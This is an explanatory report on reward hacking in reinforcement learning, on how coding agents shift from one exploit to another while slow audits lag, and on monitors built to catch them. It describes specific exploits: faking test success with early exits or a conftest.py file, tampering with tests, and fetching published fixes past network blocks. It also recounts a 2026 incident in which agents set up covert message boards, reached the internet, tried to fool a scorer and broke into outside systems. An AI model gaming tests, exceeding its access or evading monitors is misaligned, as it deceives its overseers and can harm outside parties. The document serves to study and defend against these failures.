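# Exploit migration between rounds of slow expert auditing in reinforcement learning

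## How a penalty can arrive after the exploit has gone

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and an update makes the actions behind the better-graded attempts more likely. A long-known weakness of this method is reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in ways its developers never intended. Developers can ask human experts to read a sample of the attempts, mark the cheats and penalise them. However, careful reading is slow, and training can continue in the meantime. By the time the experts reach a verdict on one cheat, the model may rely on another. "Exploit migration" is a descriptive label for that shift, not an established technical term. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a related process, evaluator–policy co-adaptation, in which a model and the system that scores it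 change in response to each other.

### A coding agent that earns its reward by passing tests

One example is a coding agent, a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code. Each task gives it a software project and a description of a bug. When the agent stops, a test suite runs, and the attempt gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. We call this the automatic reward because a machine can compute it for every attempt. A trajectory is one full attempt, with all its commands, edits and output. The model in training is the policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Training changes those probabilities, and the policy "moves" to a new behaviour when that behaviour becomes more probable.

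Developers want working code and use passing tests as a stand-in for it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) groups unit tests with user ratings and benchmark scores as proxies that track human aims incompletely. A test suite checks the result but not how the model reached it. An exploit is a way to earn the reward for passing tests without doing the task as intended. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly uses the evaluator's intent as the criterion in its guidance on cheating in evaluations, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule.

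Two exploits from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* can serve as A and B. The paper's training environments leave both open on purpose. Exploit A ends the program early with the exit code that signals success, before any test has checked an answer. Exploit B adds a file named conftest.py, which the testing tool pytest loads automatically, and code in that file changes the reported outcome to "passed". In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B favoured exploit A after training, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B favoured exploit B.

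Exploits that share a route form a family. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a large model, describes one family in which an agent given a repository-repair task fetches a fix that the project's maintainers have already published. In some trajectories the agent installed a newer release and read its source, in others it downloaded the corrected file or cloned the current repository, and in one it worked from the change history of the original bug ticket.

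The reward acts on the policy through the advantage, which measures how well a trajectory scored relative to other attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, which *MiMo-V2.6* starts from, the advantage is the trajectory's reward minus the mean reward of its group. Suppose the agent makes sixteen attempts at one bug. Three pass by exploit A, an early exit, one passes by a real repair, and twelve fail. The mean reward is 4/16, or 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update therefore reinforces each early exit as strongly as the repair, and there are three early exits and only one repair. If someone had caught the early exits before the update and set their reward to zero, the mean would have been 1/16, giving the repair an advantage of about +0.94 and each early exit about −0.06.

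### Why expert audits are few and slow

In an expert audit, a person carefully judges whether a trajectory earned its reward legitimately. Auditing every trajectory is hard partly because there are so many. Each training batch in *MiMo-V2.6* holds 1,568 prompts with sixteen attempts at each, or about 25,000 trajectories.

Long trajectories make the delay worse, because an expert may have to read a lot of text to find a single bad command. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) assembled 169 trajectories of AI agents doing research, all containing reward hacks, to test automatic monitors. The median trajectory has more than a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands per trajectory is one. The researchers planted the hacks in 128 of the 169 trajectories, so the collection is weak evidence of how often agents cheat.

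One reader is often not enough either. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of automatic judges for agents that operate computers, three annotators labelled each trajectory independently and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labelling and checks took roughly 800 human hours. *Failure as a Process* (2026) calls purely manual annotation prohibitively expensive for its 1,794 coding trajectories, which contain more than 63,000 steps. A language model drafted the labels instead, and two people then reviewed each complete trajectory and decided the final labels.

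Developers therefore audit in rounds. They draw a sample, experts judge it, and the verdicts feed back into training. The audit delay is the number of training steps between when the policy produces a trajectory and when the verdict on it takes effect. Steps are a better unit than days because the policy changes with every step.

Automatic checks can be much faster than expert audits. In the *MiMo-V2.6* run, a grading agent set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before the advantages were computed, so the penalty for any cheat it recognised applied in the same training step. Slower offline audits ran alongside, because a changing policy may find shortcuts that earlier screening missed. Slow expert reading matters most for exploits like these, which no fast check yet covers.

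### From exploit A to exploit B

The failure is easiest to follow on a timeline. The numbers below are invented, and only the order of events matters.

Around step 100, a few attempts happen to end the program early, and they pass. Their advantage is positive, so later batches contain more of them. By step 150, exploit A accounts for 60% of all passing attempts, yet the pass rate has looked healthy throughout. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the share of correct attempts as p(1 − q), where p is the share of attempts that pass and q is the share of those passes that are hacks. If p doubles from 0.25 to 0.50 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.7, correct attempts fall from 20% to 15% of the total, but the training curve shows only the rise in p.

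At step 150 the developers draw a sample, and the experts need sixty steps' worth of time to read it. While they read, exploit A drops out of use and exploit B spreads. At step 210 the verdict takes effect: from now on, any attempt that exits early earns zero. Hardly any attempt does. The penalty is stale, meaning that it targets behaviour the current policy has largely stopped producing. Attempts that rewrite the test report still earn 1, still have a positive advantage, and still become more probable with each update. (Developers might instead apply the verdict to the stored trajectories from step 150, in which case its effect depends on how far the gradient of an old action still reaches the new policy.)

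That is the strict form of the problem, in which the policy has stopped using A before the verdict on A arrives. In a weaker form, the policy still uses A regularly at step 210. The penalty works and the policy stops using A, but it switches to B, which no expert has labelled, before the next round is complete.

| Training step | What the auditors do | Strict form: main exploit | Weaker form: main exploit |
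|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Draw the first sample | A | A |
| 210 | Apply the verdict on A and draw the second sample | B | A |
| 240 | Read the second sample | B | B |
| 270 | Apply the second verdict | B, which the verdict now covers | B, which the verdict does not cover |

The last row may look odd because, on this schedule, the weaker form leaves B unpunished for longer than the strict form does, even though the first penalty worked. In the weaker form, the developers draw their second sample just as the first penalty takes effect, so it is full of early exits, and the experts spend sixty steps confirming what they already knew. The third sample, drawn at step 270, is the first to contain much of B, and the experts deliver their verdict on it at step 330.

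An audit team cannot tell from the first verdict which form it faces, because that verdict is a correct finding about A in both. The second verdict distinguishes the two forms, since it concerns B in the strict form and A again in the weaker one, but it arrives only at step 270. The team can find out at step 210, when the first penalty takes effect, by checking how common A still is in the current batch. Penalties can work much better without a delay. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), an arithmetic testbed where the researchers could check for hacking directly during training, a flat penalty on each detected hack let the true reward of a Qwen2.5-7B model recover and keep improving.

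### Why a policy would leave an exploit that nobody has punished

The weaker form is easy to explain, since the penalty removes A and something else replaces it. The strict form is more puzzling, because the update rule does not push the policy away from an exploit that always works. If all sixteen attempts use A and pass, the mean reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. Something else has to change before the policy drops A, and there are at least four candidates.

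The simplest case is a quick automatic block. Engineers who notice a leak can close it within hours, long before experts finish a formal round, so exploit A stops earning reward for reasons unrelated to any verdict. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a real instance, in which agents tried new ways to reach published fixes after the developers had removed the obvious ones. Rogero finds more widely that agents often escalate when one way of cheating is blocked, although several of his cases come from evaluations, not training.

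Competition between exploits can also drive one out, with no block and no penalty. Suppose exploit A, the early exit, passes 60% of the time because some test suites detect it, and exploit B, the rewritten report, passes 95% of the time. When half the attempts use each, the mean reward is 0.775. Attempts using B then have an average advantage of +0.175, and those using A have −0.175, so training discourages A merely because B passes more often.

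*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a partial example of models changing exploits without a penalty. Two small models were trained on programming problems in a setting where they could rewrite the tests. For about the first ten steps, their rewrites failed to earn the reward, and the models shifted to honest attempts. They later returned to rewriting, now replacing the test logic with print statements that pass trivially, and this version came to dominate training. The models changed exploits because the new one was more reliable. But the first exploit had never worked, so the experiment does not show models leaving an exploit that earned reward for one that earned more.

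The task mix may also change, and different environments permit different exploits. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models recovered a fix from the Git history (a project's stored record of changes) on one repair task, and copied a leftover build of the target software in an environment called CodeWorld. If a run moved from the first type of task to the second, the first exploit would become less frequent and the second more frequent. The policy might not have unlearned the first exploit, which could return when the old tasks did.

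Finally, if experts punished a close relative of A in an earlier round, the update that made the relative less probable may also have made A less probable before anyone judged A. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added about 15,000 training pairs, aimed at known exploits, to the roughly 30,000 already used to train a reward model (a model that predicts which response people would prefer). A policy trained against the corrected model still hacked it, mostly in different ways. This is evidence that closing one set of exploits exposes others, but it is weaker evidence about switches in the middle of training, because the policy was trained in a fresh run.

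An exploit can seem to have gone when only the wording of the outputs has changed. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers patched loopholes in simulated rule systems over as many as 100 iterations. Later outputs often kept the same exploit mechanism while their wording came to look more compliant with the patches. An auditor who defined A by its wording rather than its mechanism would mistake this for migration.

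### Early evidence that feedback has to keep pace

The idea that feedback must keep up with the policy as it changes predates coding agents. In the classic paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true score. People compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, giving feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A second network learned to predict their preferences, and the agent trained on those predictions.

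The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. One variant, which gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, did poorly. In Pong, the table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues traced the failure to the early clips, which lacked some situations the agent reached as it learned, so the predictor captured only part of the true reward. They concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

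Careless raters cannot explain the failure, because these tests used synthetic labels computed from the real game score. The comparison is still cruder than an expert audit of a coding agent. Feedback in the failed variant stopped altogether, so the result does not show how much delay a run will tolerate. Keeping pace also does not require constant effort, since the successful version asked for about half as many comparisons per unit of time once training had run twice as long. The biggest change since 2017 is how long each judgment takes. Raters then needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, while a million-character trajectory can take hours.

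The more recent *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains an automatic auditor against a policy that searches for exploits, and its update schedule takes this concern into account. The auditor must learn fast enough to catch emerging exploits, but not so fast that the policy is left with no useful signal.

### Celerity, and why it means something else here

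Criminologists call the speed of punishment celerity. Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, in *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, list it with severity and certainty as the parts of deterrence theory, and note that empirical studies include it only occasionally. Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that a short interval ties crime and punishment together more firmly in the mind. The evidence for this is weaker. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, followed drivers caught by Czech speed cameras, some of whom received their tickets within days and others only after months. A ticket cut the likelihood of speeding by 34 to 44%, and the researchers detected no robust difference between prompt and late tickets. Prompt tickets still had a "mechanical" benefit, because drivers slowed down sooner. A late ticket can work as well as an early one because the driver reads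 it, learns that someone is enforcing the limit, and expects the same on later journeys. A policy that does not anticipate penalties has no such expectation to revise, so the prospect of an audit does not deter it, and a penalty matters only through the actions whose probabilities it changes. The mechanical benefit of speed remains, and it matters more than it does for drivers, since each update before the verdict strengthens whatever currently earns reward. It is less certain that the newest models fail to anticipate penalties, because Rogero cites cases in which they reason explicitly about fooling the grader.

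## Coding runs in which new exploits followed each fix

Developers of coding models have published several accounts of agents that found a new way to get the answer after an earlier one was blocked. Rules or other models did most of the checking in these runs, and human reviewers did less of it. The accounts are therefore better evidence that one exploit can follow another than that slow verdicts cause this.

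### Reaching the published fix by other routes

The clearest sequence of fixes and new exploits comes from Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model that the Qwen team released in February 2026. The team trained several specialist models and then combined their abilities in one model. The exploits arose in the software engineering specialist. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* explains that many of this specialist's tasks came from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a public project's code. The team split each request into the project before the repair, the repair itself, and the tests that distinguish the repaired project from the unrepaired one. The agent started from the unrepaired project.

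The agent's own copy of the project may contain the published repair, because a Git history copied today includes saved states from after the repair. Earlier work had shown that an agent could list those later states and read the answer in them. The Qwen team therefore took the usual precautions of removing remotes (the stored addresses of online copies), branches and tags (named pointers to particular saved states).

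Later in training, agents began to reach the fix over the network. Some tried to reconnect the project to GitHub, while others cloned the public version or downloaded its files. The team linked this change to the model's growing capability and believed that nobody had reported it before. Agents also need the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team kept it available and wrote a rule that blocks any command containing both a repository link and a network keyword such as git, curl or wget. The agent then receives a message that the action is prohibited. After improving the rule, the team inspected trajectories by hand and concluded that it had "effectively eliminated" reward hacking.

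Here a rule blocked exploits, and people checked the result. The team does not report how many trajectories they read, which limits what the check can establish. For example, if reviewers read 100 randomly chosen trajectories and find no exploit, the true rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The sequence loosely resembles the weaker form of exploit migration, except that one route was blocked rather than penalized, and another then earned reward until someone noticed it. The match is loose because the precautions were standard and the policy may have learned to use the network without ever having relied on the Git history in this run. The case does not show the strict form either, since no exploit received a late verdict after the policy had dropped it.

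Blocking an exploit does not by itself penalize the attempt. If an agent tries to download the fix, is blocked, and then repairs the bug honestly, it earns the full reward, and the simplest kind of update reinforces every action in the trajectory, including the failed download. The Qwen team describes a block and a warning but no deduction for the attempt. A policy trained this way could keep looking for gaps even if none of its attempts succeed.

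The team's figure for this episode plots performance on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repair tasks, against training steps, with one panel for training with the block and one for training without it. With the block, the average number of turns an agent took rose from 50 to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. Without it, agents learned to extract the answer with various Git commands. A score obtained without the block can mix real repairs with retrieved answers, so the gap between the two curves does not measure lost skill.

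Another run suggests where a keyword rule might fail. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, trained the Qwen3.5-9B model on about 6,000 tasks from SWE-smith, a collection that its makers built by inserting bugs into real Python projects. In such tasks the project's ordinary public source code gives away the answer. Agents obtained it in four ways: from the Git history, with command-line download tools, through Python's package installer, and from inside a Python program. A filter that looked only for git, curl and wget could miss the last two. (Qwen offers those three words as examples, so its actual list may be longer.)

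He and colleagues found manual inspection inconvenient, so they had AI agents audit the training records instead. They then disabled Git, hid its folder, and allowed network connections only to approved services. Allowing only approved services also blocks download routes that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of forbidden commands cannot do. However, agents lose access to legitimate material that is not on the approved list, which the Qwen team had wanted to avoid. He and colleagues give no dates or frequencies for the four routes, so readers cannot tell whether one route replaced another.

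Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents used three exploits in *LEGO-RL*, a system for training coding agents inside the software that will later run them. Before the researchers added defences, the incidence was 4.6 to 20.5% for reading the Git history, 2.4 to 19.4% for editing test files, and 1.9% for downloading the reference fix. The researchers then reduced the history to a single saved state while the agent worked, placed a firewall outside its control, and withheld the tests until grading. These percentages don't cover what agents did after the researchers added the defences, so they show neither form of migration. Du and colleagues also caution that their defences address only the failures they observed.

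The same researchers found a fault that an auditor could easily mistake for an exploit. In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grading script itself applied the reference repair, so the attempt passed regardless of what the agent had done. Penalising the agent in these cases would be pointless, because only a change to the task can fix the reward.

### Which shortcuts still pay after a clean-up

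The Qwen team returned to the problem in *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), which separates two sources of contaminated reward. Static leakage comes from openings in the environment, such as leftover history, visible tests or editable test scripts. Policy-dependent shortcut access occurs when the agent looks for information outside the intended debugging work, such as an existing solution. Developers can inspect an environment for openings before training starts, but it is harder to list in advance everything a more capable policy might search for.

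The team had already removed the history that followed each original pull request and switched off the network for tasks that did not need it. It then ran an automated review of trajectories produced by a model called Qwen-Turbo on the training tasks. Overall, 59.99% of attempts passed. The table shows how often each suspicious behaviour occurred and the pass rate of the trajectories that contained it. The last column is calculated from those figures, and the categories may overlap.

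| Behaviour | Share of trajectories | Pass rate with the behaviour | Share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Static leakage* | | | |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | 19.9% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected answers | 3.69% | 47.29% | 2.9% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.25% | 41.47% | 5.7% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | 25.8% |
| Writing a patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% | 8.3% |
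| *Policy-dependent shortcuts* | | | |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | 5.2% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | 7.2% |

Only the two policy-dependent behaviours had pass rates above the average. The team infers that the clean-up had made several known leaks less useful, while actively searching for the solution could still help. This could lead a policy to shift from using those leaks to searching for the solution, but the table is a single snapshot and does not show such a shift.

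The inference is weaker than it appears because the table pools easy and hard tasks. If agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, cheating will correlate with low pass rates even where it helps them pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports this kind of pattern in finished models. Nearly all of them tried to recover the answer in a sealed environment, mostly on the hardest problems.

Training, however, depends on the advantage within each task. Suppose that on one hard task, honest attempts pass 10% of the time, attempts that tamper with the tests pass 40%, and the agent tries each approach equally often. The mean reward is then 0.25. Tampering has an average advantage of +0.15 and honest work has −0.15, so training reinforces tampering even though its 40% pass rate is far below the overall average of 60%. To predict which shortcut the policy will favour next, a developer needs pass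 rates within each task.

In the last column, retrieving a solution accounts for about one pass in twenty, because it was rare despite having the highest pass rate. Trajectories that overfitted to visible tests account for about a quarter of all passes. Some of those agents may also have solved the task properly, and reading a project's history can be ordinary engineering work, so an expert would need to decide whether the suspicious step produced the pass.

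### A monitor that gains new patterns after each interval

The Qwen team responded with a monitor, an automatic checker that reads trajectories during training. The system records each trajectory's commands, network connections, Git operations, opened and edited files, and final patch. The monitor compares this record with a list of high-risk patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that contains the merged fix. Each entry gives the visible evidence, the leak it suggests and the response. When a trajectory matches, the system penalises the relevant tokens.

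After each training interval, the team samples trajectories from the current policy, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI reviewer searches them for unfamiliar shortcuts. Patterns that recur go on the list, and the updated monitor is used in the next interval.

This works like an audit round, with a model in place of the expert. The team considers human expert review faithful and robust but says it "cannot scale". Known exploits bring an immediate penalty, while a new one earns reward at least until the next review. Prioritizing passing attempts makes sense because an exploit that fails the tests earns no reward. However, because a pattern must recur before it goes on the list, a rare exploit may survive several reviews.

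The researchers then compared Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor on three sets of repair tasks. They call a pass "hacked" if the trajectory triggered the monitor and "clean" if it did not. The ordinary pass rate counts both, and it is all that a team without a monitor would see.

| Benchmark | All passes, without → with monitor | Clean passes | Hacked passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 77.84% → 65.68% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% |
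| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 74.49% → 67.17% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.04% → 50.40% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% |
| Average | 68.79% → 61.09% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% |

Hacked passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on average, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%, but the ordinary pass rate fell on all three benchmarks. A team choosing between the two models by ordinary pass rate would have picked the one that cheated more. In the unmonitored run, the ordinary pass rate could also rise during training while clean performance deteriorated sharply at a late stage.

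The 20-point rise in clean passes likely overstates how much the model's repair skills improved. The scoring counts every flagged success as a failure, although an agent that looked up a fix might have solved the task without doing so. The unmonitored model's clean score therefore likely understates what it could do honestly.

A harder problem is that the same monitor was used to shape the training and to measure the result. A pass that uses an exploit missing from the monitor's list counts as clean. If the policy had moved from listed exploits to unlisted ones, hacked passes would have fallen and clean passes would have risen, as they did. The drop in the ordinary pass rate is some evidence against a complete switch, because equally productive new exploits would have kept the rate at its old level, but it does not rule out a partial switch. Blind human audits of the "clean" passes would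 be much stronger evidence.

The Qwen team expected migration and designed the monitor for it, but did not report which exploit appeared in which interval or how long each one lasted. The published results therefore establish neither the strict nor the weaker form.

The team's web-design experiments show another remedy, which is to change what the reward measures. When a model judged pages from source code and fixed screenshots, the policy learned to write ever longer code to raise its score. Training with a judge that operated the page in a live browser led to higher test scores, and code length stayed stable. A broader measurement like this can stop an exploit from raising the score without anyone having to describe the exploit first.

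### Searching for exploits before training and correcting rewards during it

Xiaomi put much of its effort into the stage before reinforcement learning. Its first experiments for *MiMo-V2.6* had shown a tendency towards reward hacking, so the team wrote training examples for that stage in which the model recognises a faulty step, revises it and continues with the task as specified. The team also cleaned the coding environments. Developers often build an environment with the correct repair in place, and the build can leave behind logs, compiled files or cached copies that reveal it. Xiaomi removed these remnants and the later Git history, restricted network access, and instructed agents not to retrieve existing solutions.

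A separate "hack agent" then searched the cleaned environments for exploits. It started from known examples, such as recovering a solution from a cache or from a preinstalled copy of the project, and also looked for new ones. It found many that the team had not seen in training and that the clean-up had not covered. The developers closed them and reran the agent, which repeatedly found more. They stopped when it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

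New exploits did follow each fix in this screening, but the hack agent found them, and the policy in training was not involved. The screening shows that an environment that looks clean can contain many unused exploits, so a policy that loses one may have others available. It does not show how quickly a policy would find them, because the hack agent was told to look for exploits and had examples to learn from.

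Xiaomi also used the findings of its offline audits during the run to tighten the environments further. The team does not say whether people or models did these audits, but the grader that removed the reward from confirmed hacks was a model. It compared attempts at a task side by side, could run its own tests, and confirmed a hack when it found evidence that an attempt depended on an external or leaked answer. With this correction, the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both versions of the trained model.

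That figure counts only the exploits that the grader recognised. Suppose, for illustration, that the confirmed share is 2% of a batch of 25,000 trajectories, or 500, with no false alarms. If the grader recognises 80% of exploits, the true share is 2.5%, and about 125 exploits per step keep their reward. If it recognises only 20%, the true share is 10%, and about 2,000 exploits keep it. The logged figure is 2% in both cases. A developer would see a flat, low line if the policy rarely cheated, but also if it had moved to exploits that the grader does not recognise.

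Several features of the design could widen the gap between confirmed and actual hacks. The online grader examines groups in which some attempts passed and others failed. It would not examine a group in which all sixteen attempts passed through the same leak, although Xiaomi's sampler also drops such groups, so they do not influence the update. A subset of tasks with high pass rates uses prepared scoring criteria instead of the online grader. When the grader's output is unusable, the system falls back on the original advantages, so an exploit in that group would keep its benefit.

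The grader's standard for a confirmed hack is also narrow, covering only answers that came from outside or leaked. Xiaomi compared smaller, code-only runs with and without online grading and audited the resulting patches as a maintainer of the code would. Policies trained without the grader increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation, added speculative compatibility code and changed evaluation-specific settings. These workarounds can raise the chance of passing without any stolen answer. Policies trained with the grader tended to write smaller and more precise patches, probably because the grader ranked passing solutions by quality as well as checking them for leaks.

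MiMo-V2.6 does not clearly show either form of migration, because the team has not published a dated sequence of the exploits it found. Recognised hacks are corrected too early for a long-delayed penalty to arise. A small lag remains because the run may train on trajectories from slightly older versions of the policy, though a separate rule discards tokens that are too outdated.

### Why these runs do not isolate delay

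The checks in these runs worked at different speeds. Xiaomi's grader removed the reward from recognised hacks before the update, the Qwen monitor needed at least one review to learn a new pattern, and the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next had to notice the network routes before they could write a rule. The published rates cannot be used to judge whether faster checks worked better, because they measure different things. Xiaomi's 2% refers to confirmed hacks during training, Qwen's 0.56% to flagged passes on benchmarks, and the percentages from Du and colleagues to behaviour before any defence. The checkers also used different definitions of cheating.

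None of these developers experimentally varied the audit delay. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Qwen-Turbo with and without its monitor, which varies only whether a check exists. A proper test would train the same model on the same tasks several times, changing only the number of steps before each verdict takes effect. It would also need a separate measure of true performance that is not used in training, so that exploits the monitor missed could not be mistaken for improvements.

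Holding the tasks constant matters because developers often change them during a long run. In *Maco-RL*, Qwen3.5-27B first trained on code repair, terminal work and office tasks. A second stage continued from that point and added feature development in the CodeWorld environment, which received 35% of the attempts allotted to new tasks. The model therefore could not use the leftover-build exploit in CodeWorld until the second stage, regardless of any earlier fixes.

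## What happened when detection took months, and when patches were immediate

Without an experiment that varies the audit delay, the nearest substitute is to compare a slow case with a fast one. New exploits followed the fixes in both. In the slow case, OpenAI's agents misused an internal system for weeks in 2026 before the company closed the routes they were using. In the fast case, researchers built simulated rule systems in which every loophole was patched as soon as the training iteration ended.

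### The OpenAI incident, date by date

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes what led to the attack, using a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. In his account, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for over two months, and the company "remained ignorant" of this until a crash in early July. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and shortly after that they reached the internet.

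Two documents published on 26 August 2026 make it possible to check this. OpenAI's technical report on the incident covers April to July. Two staff members of METR, an independent research organisation, and one from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It officially covers 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. They relied mostly on what OpenAI told them about the crash and the repairs.

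The system was Artifactory, a server from which agents could install software packages. OpenAI meant to isolate agents working on different tasks, but the agents shared this server and could leave each other notes on it. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | Setting | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Not stated | Wrote the first known file to the server | No response reported |
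| 8 May | Training | Tried to reach the internet through the server and failed | No response reported |
| 12–13 May | Training | Posted the first message and began to use the server as a message board | No response reported |
| 26 May | Not stated | Reached the internet through the server | A team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Evaluation | Gained administrator access to the server | Investigated an alert but let the evaluation continue |
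| 4–7 July | Evaluation | Overloaded the server until it failed | Rebuilt the server, closed the known routes and resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Evaluation | Reached the internet again and opened a new message channel | No response before 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Evaluation | Broke into Hugging Face | No response before 19 July |
| 19–20 July | Evaluation | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Followed up an alert, stopped the evaluations and connected its agents to the attack |
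| 25 July | All uses | | Stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

"Over two months" is accurate if the count starts with the first file, which appeared 75 days before the crash, but not if it starts with the first message, which came 53 days before.

Rogero's claim that OpenAI knew nothing until July conflicts with the company's own report. An internal team saw the message board in use about two weeks after the first post. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board's existence and significance when they repaired the server in July, so Rogero's claim may fit them better than the company as a whole. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face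 breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The evidence supports the claim that new misuse followed the repair within days. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that afternoon, and the first success came at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. The first message on a new channel followed at 16:01 that day. Rogero therefore has these two events in the wrong order, although the agents did gain broader internet access on 9 July. METR's independent reading of the transcripts supports the date of the new channel. It also shows that use spread quickly, with 53 agents posting on the main board within three hours of its first message and roughly 1,200 taking part by 13 July.

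### Which events belonged to training, and which earned reward

Unlike a training reward, an evaluation score does not normally change the model. According to the main text of OpenAI's report, the events of 8 and 12–13 May took place in training runs, although the report's closing table lists the file an agent asked for on 12 May as missing from an evaluation. All the events in the table above from 26 June to 20 July took place in evaluations.

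After the repair of 6 July, the agents found the new routes of 8 July by looking for them while working on their tasks, so these events don't show a policy learning a replacement exploit from reward. A capable agent may not need any training updates to switch exploits, so even an audit that finishes within a single training step could come too late to prevent the switch.

Training may still have made the agents more inclined to look. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning of models in past training runs and found that this kind of conduct had earned reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Other agents earned reward after probing parts of their environment that they had no legitimate reason to access. In rare cases agents improvised ways to communicate,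 and training reinforced this too.

In one run that contributed to the research model, probing became more frequent over the part of training that OpenAI examined. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. One would expect these increases if each update rewarded the conduct a little more, but one might also expect them from a model that was simply becoming more capable. OpenAI had no comparison run in which the conduct went unrewarded.

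OpenAI does not state whether the attempts on 8 May or 12 May earned any reward, though the 8 May attempt failed to obtain the material its task required. OpenAI does say that the agents behind the new channel in July had trained while the old one was open.

Agents in the evaluation also passed over an exploit that would have worked. According to METR, within hours of opening the main board, they had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they obtained each answer and disqualify them. Many then spent days looking for ways to fool that check, which OpenAI had never switched on, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. Expecting an audit was enough to move agents from one exploit to another, although no penalty had taught them to expect it. That weakens the assumption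 that a penalty can influence a model only through past updates, at least for agents that can read about how their work will be scored.

Many of the agents that coordinated the attack stopped abruptly on 12 July, and METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs before they could submit anything. So they may not have received even a test score.

### SocioHack: a patch after every iteration

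*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* introduced SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two are based on real regulations. From these, the researchers removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, then tested whether a model in training would find those loopholes again. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move the planted loopholes into invented worlds.

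The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and scoring criteria, then writes a plan for getting a high score. It is not told to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, translates the plan into specific actions, works out their consequences and scores the result. After each training iteration, the system turns every successful loophole into a new written rule and adds it to the policy's instructions. Any later plan that breaks one of these rules earns zero, so a loophole can earn reward in the iteration in which it first appears but is patched before the next.

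A valid plan earns a reward of R = η + q, where q is the plan's rank within its group, from 0 to 1, and η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise. A plan that sets a new record can therefore earn up to 2. Unlike an ordinary pass-or-fail coding reward, this bonus rewards continued improvement.

On the 32 historical systems, the policy rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes on average, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. The same Gemini model judged the matches, and it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Two methods that involve no training serve as baselines for the rediscovery rate.

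| Share of known or planted loopholes found | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans sampled at once, without patches or training | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches, without training | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

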